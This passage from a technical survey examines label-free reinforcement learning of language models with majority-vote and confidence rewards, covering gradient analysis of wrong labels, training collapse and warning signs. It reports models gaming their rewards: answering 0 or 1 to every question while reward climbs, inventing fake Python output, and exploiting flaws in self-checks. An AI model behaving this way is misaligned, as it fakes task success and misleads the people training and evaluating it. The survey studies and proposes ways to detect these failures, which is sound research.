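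If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is zero and $R$ approaches zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If $\rho_e$ is positive, $R$ instead approaches $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, and increasing the batch size cannot reduce it below that limit.

Real gold gradients are much less aligned than the northward pushes on the map. Wilson and colleagues measured a $\rho_g$ of about 0.02, so the shared signal overtakes the question-specific part at around 50 questions. If half the labels are wrong and the errors are as large as the gold gradients but unrelated to one another, the misdirection is 0.62 with 16 questions, 0.29 with 256 and 0.11 with 2,048. If the errors were as aligned with one another as the gold gradients are, the misdirection would stay near 0.5 in large batches.

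The idea comes from earlier work on ordinary supervised learning. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) used it to explain how networks can learn from data with many wrong labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measured less alignment among the gradients of mislabelled examples than among those of correctly labelled ones, which networks learn earlier. Wilson and colleagues applied the idea to the difference between two rewards.

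### Comparing the updates on five models

To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every rollout. Changing the reward changes only the weight of each gradient in the sum, so they could compare different rewards on the same text.

Even two gold updates point in noticeably different directions if they come from different questions, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and computed three cosines: $X$ between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, $Y$ between the two gold updates, and $Z$ between the two vote updates. The ratio

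$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

removes the noise from sampling questions. It estimates the cosine between the vote and gold updates in an unlimited batch. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, $0.399/\sqrt{0.438 \times 0.362}$ is about 1.00. The published estimate is 1.013, a difference too small to matter.

| Model before training | Questions | Vote with gold | Gold with gold | $c_\infty$ (95% interval) |
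|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.818 | 0.799 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.399 | 0.438 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

Unlike a true cosine, this estimate can exceed 1 because it is a ratio of noisy numbers. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B still includes a cosine of 0.92, an angle of 23°.

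On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were about as unrelated to each other as the gradients from a random reward. Their average alignment was 0.0004 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0002 where it was wrong, compared with 0.022 and 0.0066 for the gold gradients. A question with a right majority can still produce an error because Wilson and colleagues judged the majority on separate samples. The summed error also grew roughly with the square root of the batch size, as the theory predicts.

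These comparisons leave out some of the worst pseudo-labels. If none of a question's 16 rollouts is correct, gold labels give no update, but the vote still rewards a wrong answer. The main results cover only questions with both correct and incorrect rollouts, which were 164 of the 256 in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch. Adding the rest barely changed $c_\infty$, which was 0.985, but it raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75 and the angle between the two updates from about 22° to 28°. Real training includes these questions, so more of the vote's error has to cancel out there than in the table's results.

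### Random errors and systematic errors

If each gold reward $r$ flips between 0 and 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$. The expected update, before any division by the standard deviation, is therefore the gold update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the expected update has the same direction as the gold update and is 40% as large.

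*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives the more general factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the chance of rewarding a wrong rollout and $\rho^-$ the chance of rejecting a correct one. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model learns when the factor is positive, makes no progress when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative.

Wilson and colleagues compared random label flips with flips that followed a rule, which marked the longest correct rollouts as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. Both versions used the same rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

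| Share of rewards flipped | $c_\infty$, flipped at random | $c_\infty$, flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips preserved the update's direction. Flipping 20% of rewards by length turned the update about 73° away from the one computed with gold labels, and flipping 31% made it point slightly against it. This rule is harsher than most real errors because it always picks the rollouts that mislead the model about length, but it shows that the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much wrong labels change the update's direction.

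More realistic rewards fell between these extremes:

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | $c_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Answer of a randomly chosen rollout | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor), adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |

Every method except the majority vote favours a particular kind of response on every question, such as a confident one. The resulting deviations from gold are modest, at 11° to 16°, but larger batches cannot remove them. Their size also depends on the model. On the two Llama models, Intuitor's length-adjusted cosine with gold was only 0.79 and 0.76, an angle of about 40°.

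Alignment between errors does not by itself determine how much damage they do. The reward model's errors were more aligned with one another than the length rule's, yet its update stayed much closer to the gold update. Errors that point partly along the gold direction mostly change the size of the update, which may explain the difference.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training models to the end. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers and introduced errors into an otherwise accurate checker. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers written in English also only slowed learning, because the models found ways around the rule. Qwen, for example, switched to Chinese.

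Rewarding wrong answers that contained a particular word did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off early at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker, because the models had learned to write imitation Python code and make up its output. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. Accepting them on only one side of the correct answer rewarded fewer wrong answers at the start than accepting them on both sides, but it did more harm because the error pushed every answer the same way.

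### Wrong labels taken from the model itself

In label-free training, the wrong labels are the model's own most common answers, so experiments that use a model's mistakes as labels resemble it more closely than experiments with random or rule-based errors. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some ground-truth labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most models performed about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse when 50% or more were replaced.

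Zhu and Kang (2026) are less optimistic in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" labels in a widely used test of noisy training were in fact correct. After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as labels. Compared with training on clean labels, accuracy over five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. When the labels were random whole numbers, the model became less accurate than it was before training.

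These results are compatible with the account by Wilson and colleagues, but they show a limit to it. Unrelated errors cancel only relative to a gold signal, and no gold signal remains when every label is wrong. How much that signal shrinks also matters. Zhu and Kang gave wrong labels even to questions the model could usually answer, which withheld the reward from many correct rollouts. A majority vote produces a wrong label only when some wrong answer is more common than the correct one, so it usually withholds the reward from fewer correct rollouts. Having half the labels wrong is therefore likely to do less harm when the labels come from a vote.

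Some models tolerate less noise than the theory allows. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH500 when the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, and 75.85% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts that this would only slow learning.

### Why gold labels still end ahead

Gold and vote training produced different models even though their updates were nearly identical at each step. Wilson and colleagues ran both from the same starting weights, with the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, pass@1 on MATH500 had risen by 26.2 points with gold labels and 23.7 with votes. The difference was much larger in maj@64, which rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with gold labels but only to 77.2% with votes. Vote training mostly made single rollouts agree more often with the answer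 the model already favoured, while gold training also made the favoured answer correct more often.

Gold labels also did better in a second pair of runs, compared after ten steps on the hardest problems. Across both pairs, the runs with gold labels scored 4.9 points higher on maj@64, while repeat runs with the same reward differed by at most one point. Doubling the vote batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, as would be expected if noise within each batch was no longer the main problem.

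Errors can build up from one step to the next. If the errors at different steps were unrelated, their sum would grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, a power of 0.5. Over nine steps, the measured power was 0.594, compared with 0.540 for a version with randomised signs. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.005$). The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. Nine steps are too few to predict how the errors would build up over hundreds.

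The runs also cover only one model, and Qwen models can improve on mathematics even with meaningless rewards. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a related model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the MATH training problems with a majority-vote reward. As training continued, the model came to answer "1" to almost every question. Only about 2.4% of the gold answers were 1, so accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising. These errors all had the same direction. Wilson and colleagues had their most precise evidence of harmless errors for this same model, which suggests that measuring the errors before training cannot guarantee that they stay unrelated.

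### Choosing questions and labels

The most useful precaution is to train on fresh, varied questions in batches well above the crossover, which Wilson and colleagues put at 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. A batch of a few hundred is comfortably above that range. An AIME set, with 30 problems, is below it, and each new pass over the same problems can repeat the same errors.

Lin and colleagues found signs of such damage when they tracked individual problems during TTRL, which trains on the same questions repeatedly. Across three models, 21.6% of the problems became less accurate, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. This did not show in average accuracy because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. On MATH500, the damage affected 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Repetition is therefore not the only cause, and a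 model whose majority answers are mostly right at the start suffers less damage.

Labels should also come from the current model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the rollouts with the untrained model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of questions, close to the 35% for current votes, but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, while current votes delivered 98%. Misdirection rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so the older labels mainly shrank the update. This may explain why Shafayat and colleagues got about as good results with fixed labels from the untrained model as with repeated votes.

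Finally, a trainer can use a small labelled sample to check whether wrong majorities tend to share an option letter, a particular number or an unusually short solution. Shuffling the options deals with a bias towards one letter, but a misconception that affects many questions has no simple fix. If a model misunderstands how a class of drugs works, for example, its wrong answers about those drugs will reinforce one another at any batch size. Wilson and colleagues tested only vote-based reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, so their results give little reassurance about medicine or GPQA. Nobody has made the same comparison for CANON or U-OPSD.

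## How training collapses, and how to catch it

Unrelated errors can largely cancel out early in training, but rewarding agreement can later produce errors in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. At step 846, the model was asked how to make a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. For a question about the top speed of a wheel turning against friction, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every rollout for both questions ended in 0, so every rollout earned the full reward.

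In a collapse, accuracy falls while the reward stays high or keeps rising. A vote compares a rollout only with other rollouts for the same question, so a model that always answers 0 gets the same reward as one that answers every question correctly. In both cases every group of rollouts is unanimous, and GRPO's updates shrink to zero. Training can end near either outcome, depending on how the model becomes unanimous.

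### Sharpening on a single question

Shafayat and colleagues credit Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) with proposing sharpening as the key to self-improvement. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where sharpening leads when the reward is a majority vote. They assume that each round of training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. If that model gives the majority answer with probability $p$, the best possible result of the round is

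$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

In other words, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the model answers 12 in 60% of rollouts and 14 in the rest, and $\beta$ is 1. If every round reaches its best possible result, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 12 | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
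| Answers 14 | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% | 1% |

The numbers are the same whichever answer is right, but accuracy rises from 60% to 99% if the right answer is 12 and falls from 40% to 1% if it is 14.

In the theorem, $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance from $p$ to $p^*$. As $p$ approaches 1, the total probability of all other answers is then multiplied by at most $1 - \eta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$ each round. The theorem states a faster rate, $e^{-1/\beta}$, but the proof supports it only when every update goes all the way to $p^*$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the probability of answering 14 would eventually halve about every eleven rounds.

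Many training programs instead measure the KL penalty from a fixed copy of the original model. The formula then gives a ceiling, which is 80% in this example. The ceiling hardly matters in practice because the penalty is usually weak. With the penalty strength of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, the ceiling is indistinguishable from 100%.

He et al. checked the theorem on four problems from MATH500, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answers began with only 7% to 15% of the votes, but they never changed, and after 50 steps each had at least 98.5%. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward for confident text. The model's preferred answer switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it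 already preferred.

They also trained on six problems where the most highly rewarded rollout was usually wrong, and two unseen problems went from wrong to right. However, individual training had already corrected the same two problems, so they are weak evidence about a typical unseen question.

The theorem does not predict the failure of Qwen2.5-3B. If every question kept its original majority answer, accuracy would settle at the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than that of a single rollout. A model that answers 0 to everything no longer gives most of its original majority answers, so the first assumption fails. The assumption can also fail in a way that raises accuracy above that level. In TTRL, a single rollout after training was often more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote. In both cases, training on some questions changed the majority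 answers to other questions. The theorem does not account for this because it treats each question separately.

### Rise and fall on thousands of questions

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO, with eight rollouts for each, to see what happens when questions share a model. At first, accuracy on AIME and AMC problems matched that of training with gold labels and sometimes exceeded it. Later, accuracy fell while the average vote share kept rising. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

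Some settings made training collapse sooner. With 32 rollouts per question it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole first pass. More rollouts give a better estimate of the majority answer, but He and colleagues argue that they also push the model harder towards that answer. Reusing old rollouts was far more damaging. Splitting each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates meant that most updates used text from an earlier version of the model, and training collapsed within 20 steps. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

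When SRT trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, the model collapsed just as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. By step 1,200, it answered every question with 1, surrounded by meaningless text. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO. On the easier MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed only after more than two passes through the data.

An answer that the model gives regardless of the question probably starts winning votes on hard questions. Suppose the model has drifted into answering "1" in 10% of its rollouts, whatever the question. On an easy question, where 60% of rollouts are correct, "1" loses the vote. On a hard question, the correct answer might get 8% and each of many wrong answers even less, so "1" wins. Training then rewards "1", which makes it more common on other questions too, and it starts to win votes on easier ones. Wrong labels that used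 to be unrelated are now the same, so their effects on the model add up instead of cancelling.

Rewards based on confidence fail differently. He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and data, after tuning the settings for each:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly.
- With the probability of the whole rollout as the reward, answers became very short. Every extra token lowers that probability. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and twenty have 0.12.
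- With two rewards that average confidence over tokens, the model began to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average.

Self-certainty did much worse in experiments by Rahman and colleagues, where training collapsed in every setting they tried. Even a model specialised in mathematics collapsed after only about 200 steps. They did not tune the hyperparameters for each reward, which may explain part of the difference.

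### Small and easy training sets

He and colleagues next trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 questions held across three random seeds. Training on 32 questions also changed the model less. The trained model's KL divergence from the original reached 0.057, about half the value for 512 questions.

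Even training on a small set of questions with almost entirely wrong labels did not cause collapse in an experiment by He and colleagues. They chose 32 questions on which the untrained model gave the same wrong answer in a large majority of samples. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest why small question sets are safer. With 30 questions, the model soon settles on one answer to each, so the votes become unanimous and the updates stop. With thousands, the model keeps encountering new questions on which its rollouts disagree. A habit of answering 1 increases the reward on all of them, whereas learning the answer to one question doesn't increase the reward on the next.

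Difficulty matters as well as size. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 questions, selected either by the untrained model's accuracy or by its vote share, which needs no labels. The model did not collapse in three passes, or about 1,090 updates, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with gold labels. The average reward quickly settled at about 0.9, so a shortcut could add little. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable on these questions. Shafayat and colleagues caution that collapse could still occur with longer training.

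### Whether collapse is unavoidable

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that tuning can only delay it. Their experiments support this when a model trains for a long time on a large, hard set of questions labelled by its current version. The claim is too strong in general, because training on the small sets and the easy third of DAPO remained stable for as long as anyone continued it. The reward also doesn't favour collapse over accuracy, since any model that always gives the same answer to the same question earns the maximum.

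Wilson and colleagues found that unrelated errors cancel out, but their training runs lasted 20 steps. Collapse on DAPO usually took hundreds, and the errors may not stay unrelated for that long. Large batches of fresh questions help unrelated errors cancel out, but a long supply of fresh, hard questions keeps rewarding any answer the model can use for every question. A trainer can therefore use varied questions for a short run, or train for longer on a small or easy set. However, Lin and colleagues found that on a small set, accuracy on individual questions can still fall without lowering the average.

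Taking the labels from a fixed model removes the shortcut. If the labels come from the model before training, answering 1 earns a reward only on questions whose label is 1. Shafayat and colleagues found that such labels made training much more stable. The rollouts still need to be fresh. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single batch of rollouts and votes, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero.

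### Models that collapse early

Rahman and colleagues tested the majority-vote reward on Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 training questions. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, improved reliably, and it did so on both mathematics and science. A general Qwen2.5 model, whose size the paper gives as 3 billion parameters in one place and 1.5 billion in another, improved on science and then collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. On graph puzzles, wrong labels and a shortage of training questions both hurt the Qwen models' performance.

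The models that failed had usually learned their training answers fastest. When trained on only eight mathematics questions with gold labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. At those steps, Llama had gained only 10.8 points on MATH500 and Qwen had gained 29.7. Llama had apparently memorised the answers without learning much about how to reach them.

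Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the cause. Rahman and colleagues asked another language model to judge whether the reasoning in each rollout supported its final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Even among correct mathematics answers, Llama's reasoning supported the answer much less often than Qwen's did. These judgements are imperfect but reasonably consistent. Two pairs of judge models had Cohen's kappa scores of 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-3B's answer of 0 after a correct calculation is an extreme case of reasoning that does not support the final answer.

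Rahman and colleagues tested whether better reasoning would help by fine-tuning a Llama-3.2-3B base model on 43,500 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. They trained one version on full reasoning traces and another on final solutions only. After reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward, the first version improved on mathematics and on unseen science questions, while the second made no substantial gains. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit of the traces but could not replace them. This fix still depends on outside supervision, because they kept only traces that ended in the correct answer.

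He et al. found a similar benefit from earlier fine-tuning. By step 200, the pseudo-rewards of Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never matched the gold rewards, while those of a version fine-tuned for reasoning stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. Fine-tuning also delayed collapse in Llama-3.1-8B, whose base version failed by step 40. Larger models were not safer, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, perhaps because a larger model fits bad labels faster.

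He et al. propose testing a model by how long it takes to collapse. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the step at which fewer than 1% of the pseudo-rewards match the gold rewards. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Testing all seven used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with gold labels.

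He et al. say that the test needs no gold labels, but they define it by comparing pseudo-rewards with gold rewards, so measuring it as defined does require them. A trainer without labels could instead record when the model starts giving the same answer to most questions, though the experiments did not test this. The evidence for the test is also limited to seven models and gains on AIME 2024, and it concerns training with gold labels. An early collapse is a reason to avoid a model for label-free training, but a late one does not guarantee that such training will improve the model.

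### Warning signs without labels

The clearest sign of a collapsing vote is the same answer to unrelated questions. With $\hat{a}_x$ as the majority answer to question $x$, a trainer can track the share of $M$ questions that have the most common majority answer:

$$C = \max_a \frac{1}{M}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_x = a].$$

On open-ended mathematics, $C$ should be small, but some answers are naturally common, so a trainer should compare it with its value before training. On four-option questions, $C$ is at least 25% even when the model is working properly, so the trainer should shuffle the options and track their content instead of their letters.

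The failure can also be visible at the end of the reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a rollout from a model trained with a majority-vote reward. The model simplifies a fraction correctly, adds the numerator and denominator to get 142, and then answers 0. Reading a few dozen rollouts at each checkpoint would catch this without gold labels.

Other signs are easier to measure but harder to interpret:

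| Sign | Where it appeared | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share close to 1 | Collapse with a majority-vote reward | It is also normal on small or easy sets |
| Falling token entropy | Majority-vote and entropy rewards | It also falls in successful training, and SRT's collapsed model wrote nearly random text |
| Sudden change in length | Longer with entropy rewards, shorter with a probability reward | Some successful models also write longer solutions |
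| Fewer readable answers | U-OPSD with reverse KL, CANON with a live teacher | Answers stay readable when the model always answers 0 |
| Jump in KL divergence from the original model | SRT | A slow decline may produce no clear jump |

When a method leaves unreadable answers out of the vote, as SRT does, the number of readable answers needs separate tracking. If seven of eight rollouts reach the length limit before giving an answer, the vote is unanimous because it counts only one answer.

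A trainer should also check these signs on unlabelled questions outside the training set. A model can learn a separate answer to each of 30 training questions and still have started to answer 1 to every other question. If $C$ rises sharply on new questions, it makes sense to stop training and return to a checkpoint from before the rise. None of these studies tested this rule, and it would miss a slow loss of accuracy or a misconception that leads to many different wrong answers.

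### Early stopping

A small labelled set can show more directly when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 questions, and stopped SRT when accuracy on them was highest. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so it was also close to its highest when training stopped. Labelling these questions takes far less work than labelling the training set, but stopping early only preserves the gain made before the decline.

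### Votes from another wording or a slower model

Zhang and colleagues designed Co-rewarding to make the vote more robust. In its first version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each training question. The model being trained answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other. If five of eight rollouts answer 12 to the original question but five of eight answer 14 to the rephrased one, the rollouts on the original question are rewarded for answering 14. This makes it harder for an answer that depends on the wording to reinforce itself.

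The second version keeps the original wording and takes the vote from a moving-average (EMA) teacher, like the one tested with U-OPSD, so a sudden fault in the student affects the labels only gradually. Each update averages the teacher's old weights with the student's, with the old weights counting for 99% at the start of training and 99.99% by the end. The third version combines the first two.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO questions.

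| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 26.15 | 21.08 | 4.58 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.06 | 40.81 | 9.17 |
| Vote from another wording | 73.8 | 75.89 | 43.83 | 10.63 |
| Vote from a slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.89 | 48.49 | 14.27 |
| Both | 79.2 | 90.45 | 48.95 | 15.10 |
| Gold labels | 83.6 | 85.14 | 52.86 | 20.63 |

The slow teacher made the larger difference, but its lead over gold labels on GSM8K is less impressive than it looks. The untrained model scored 26% on these grade-school problems even though it scored 71% on competition problems, so much of the improvement must come from something other than better math, such as finishing answers in the right format.

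Rewording prevented collapse on the easier MATH problems but not on DAPO. A model can still earn the full reward by answering 0 to both wordings. Part of the benefit comes from training on more text. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on both wordings of the MATH problems but used each wording's own vote, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 89.76% to 93.48%. Exchanging the votes raised it only to 93.70%. The exchange helped more on AMC, raising accuracy from 49.70% to 51.20%.

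The slow teacher remained stable on both datasets, but the published curves cover only about 300 steps. It too will eventually follow the student, so slowing it down may only delay collapse. A frozen teacher can't follow the student, but it gave lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO scored 78.0% on MATH500 with a frozen teacher and 80.6% with the slow one.

### Checking the answer or the path to it

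*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan et al., 2026) trains one model both to answer questions and to judge answers. The majority vote supplies imperfect labels for training the judge, which then removes pseudo-labels it classifies as wrong. On mathematics benchmarks, CoVerRL did 4.7–5.9% better than other label-free methods, and the accuracy of the model's judgements rose from around 55% to over 85%. The judge can correct a wrong majority only if it learns from other questions what a sound solution looks like. If most of the votes reflect the same misconception, the judge learns it too.

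CoVo looks for agreement in the reasoning as well as in the answers. For each rollout, it measures how consistently the intermediate steps point to the final answer (Con) and how much they swing towards other answers (Vol). As He and colleagues describe it, the reward for a group of $G$ rollouts with the same answer is

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathrm{Con}_i \cdot \big[\cos(\mathrm{Vol}_i),\ \sin(\mathrm{Vol}_i)\big] \right\| + r_{\text{cur}},$$

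where $r_{\text{cur}}$ is an additional reward term. Each rollout contributes an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. If two rollouts both have a consistency of 0.8 and the same volatility, the first term is 0.8. If their arrows are at right angles, it falls to 0.57.

Such a reward should penalise a rollout that calculates 68.4 and then answers 0, but it could not detect one that works towards 0 from the first line, because that reasoning would be consistent. He and colleagues did not include CoVo in their experiments, so their results don't show whether it delays collapse.

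Checking answers with a program is more reliable than taking a vote among the model's own answers, because the check does not change as the model changes. A program can test a proposed integral by evaluating it at several points, run code against tests, or verify a formal proof. Where these checks are available, they replace the vote, and a model cannot pass them by answering 0 to everything.

He et al. tested a related idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model was rewarded based on its own checks, and it learned much more than when it was rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, it began to exploit mistakes in its checking, but the accuracy of the rewards later recovered to above 50%.

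The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the judgement still came from the model. A few lines of code could check a Countdown answer correctly every time, but no comparable program can decide whether a medical diagnosis is right.

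## Tasks whose answers cannot be counted

If a model summarises the same article eight times, it will probably write eight different texts. Under exact matching, each text gets one vote, even if all eight report the same facts. Translations, essays and most code have the same problem. To train on such tasks without labels, researchers have replaced the vote with similarity of meaning, agreement across questions, the model's checks of its own answers, or agreement between different models.

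### Voting by similarity

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, count similar responses as partial votes for one another. A small separate network, called a sentence embedding model, turns each response $a_j$ into a vector $e_j$. Texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. In a set $\mathcal{C}$ of responses to the same input, the score of a response is its average cosine similarity to the others:

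$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{k \neq j} \frac{e_j \cdot e_k}{\|e_j\|\,\|e_k\|}.$$

Suppose the first of three translations has a similarity of 0.9 to the second and 0.8 to the third, and the second and third have a similarity of 0.6. The translations' scores are then 0.57, 0.50 and 0.47. The first becomes the preferred response and the third the rejected one. The model then trains on this pair with DPO, much as in ScPO.

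The method samples 64 responses per input. Before scoring them, it clusters them and keeps only the largest cluster, so that off-topic responses do not distort the result. Unlike EMPO, it then ranks the responses within that cluster.

Jiang and colleagues tested six models on translating text into English and summarizing news and medical articles. They compared semantic voting with self-judging, where the model grades its own responses on a five-point scale, and with favoring low-entropy responses. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over four source languages.

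| Model | Untrained | Self-judging | Low entropy | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen-3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama-1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Semantic voting is the only one of the three methods that never lowered the average, though it barely helped Llama-8B. Building its preference pairs also took at most a few percent of the time the other two methods needed. Some of the gains may come from formatting. Llama-3B started well below the much smaller Qwen-1.5B, which suggests it often failed to put its translation in the required box.

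The models trained on the same texts they were tested on, but much of the improvement carried over to older translation sets. On those sets, Qwen-1.5B's average score rose from 18.6 to 20.9 and Llama-1B's from 7.3 to 8.2, although Llama-1B got worse at French.

As a control, Jiang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Training on the swapped pairs nearly always left the model worse than before training, so the similarity scores carry some information about quality, though not much. Their rank correlation with the ratings of MetricX, a model trained to assess translations, was between 0.10 and 0.24. At 0.24, the two rankings put about 62% of pairs in the same order. Semantic voting uses only the highest and lowest scores, where the order is probably more reliable.

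If most of the 64 translations contain the same mistake, a correct translation looks like the outlier. Embeddings can also miss errors, because a sentence that has lost the word "not" can have nearly the same vector as the original. Text similarity would be a poor measure of correctness for code, where one wrong comparison sign can break a program. The method also favours typical responses. After training, the spread of Qwen-7B's translations in the embedding space had shrunk by 13% to 21%, which matters little for translation but would be a real drawback for essays.

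People can grade the answers to every task in these experiments. Translations and summaries have human-written references, and another language model chose the better response in a test on general instructions.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for agreement between the answers to different questions. ICM turns each task into claims that are true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". This format suits open-ended work because a model that can judge such claims can serve as a reward model for training another model to write.

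Let $D$ be a set of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. ICM looks for the labels with the highest score

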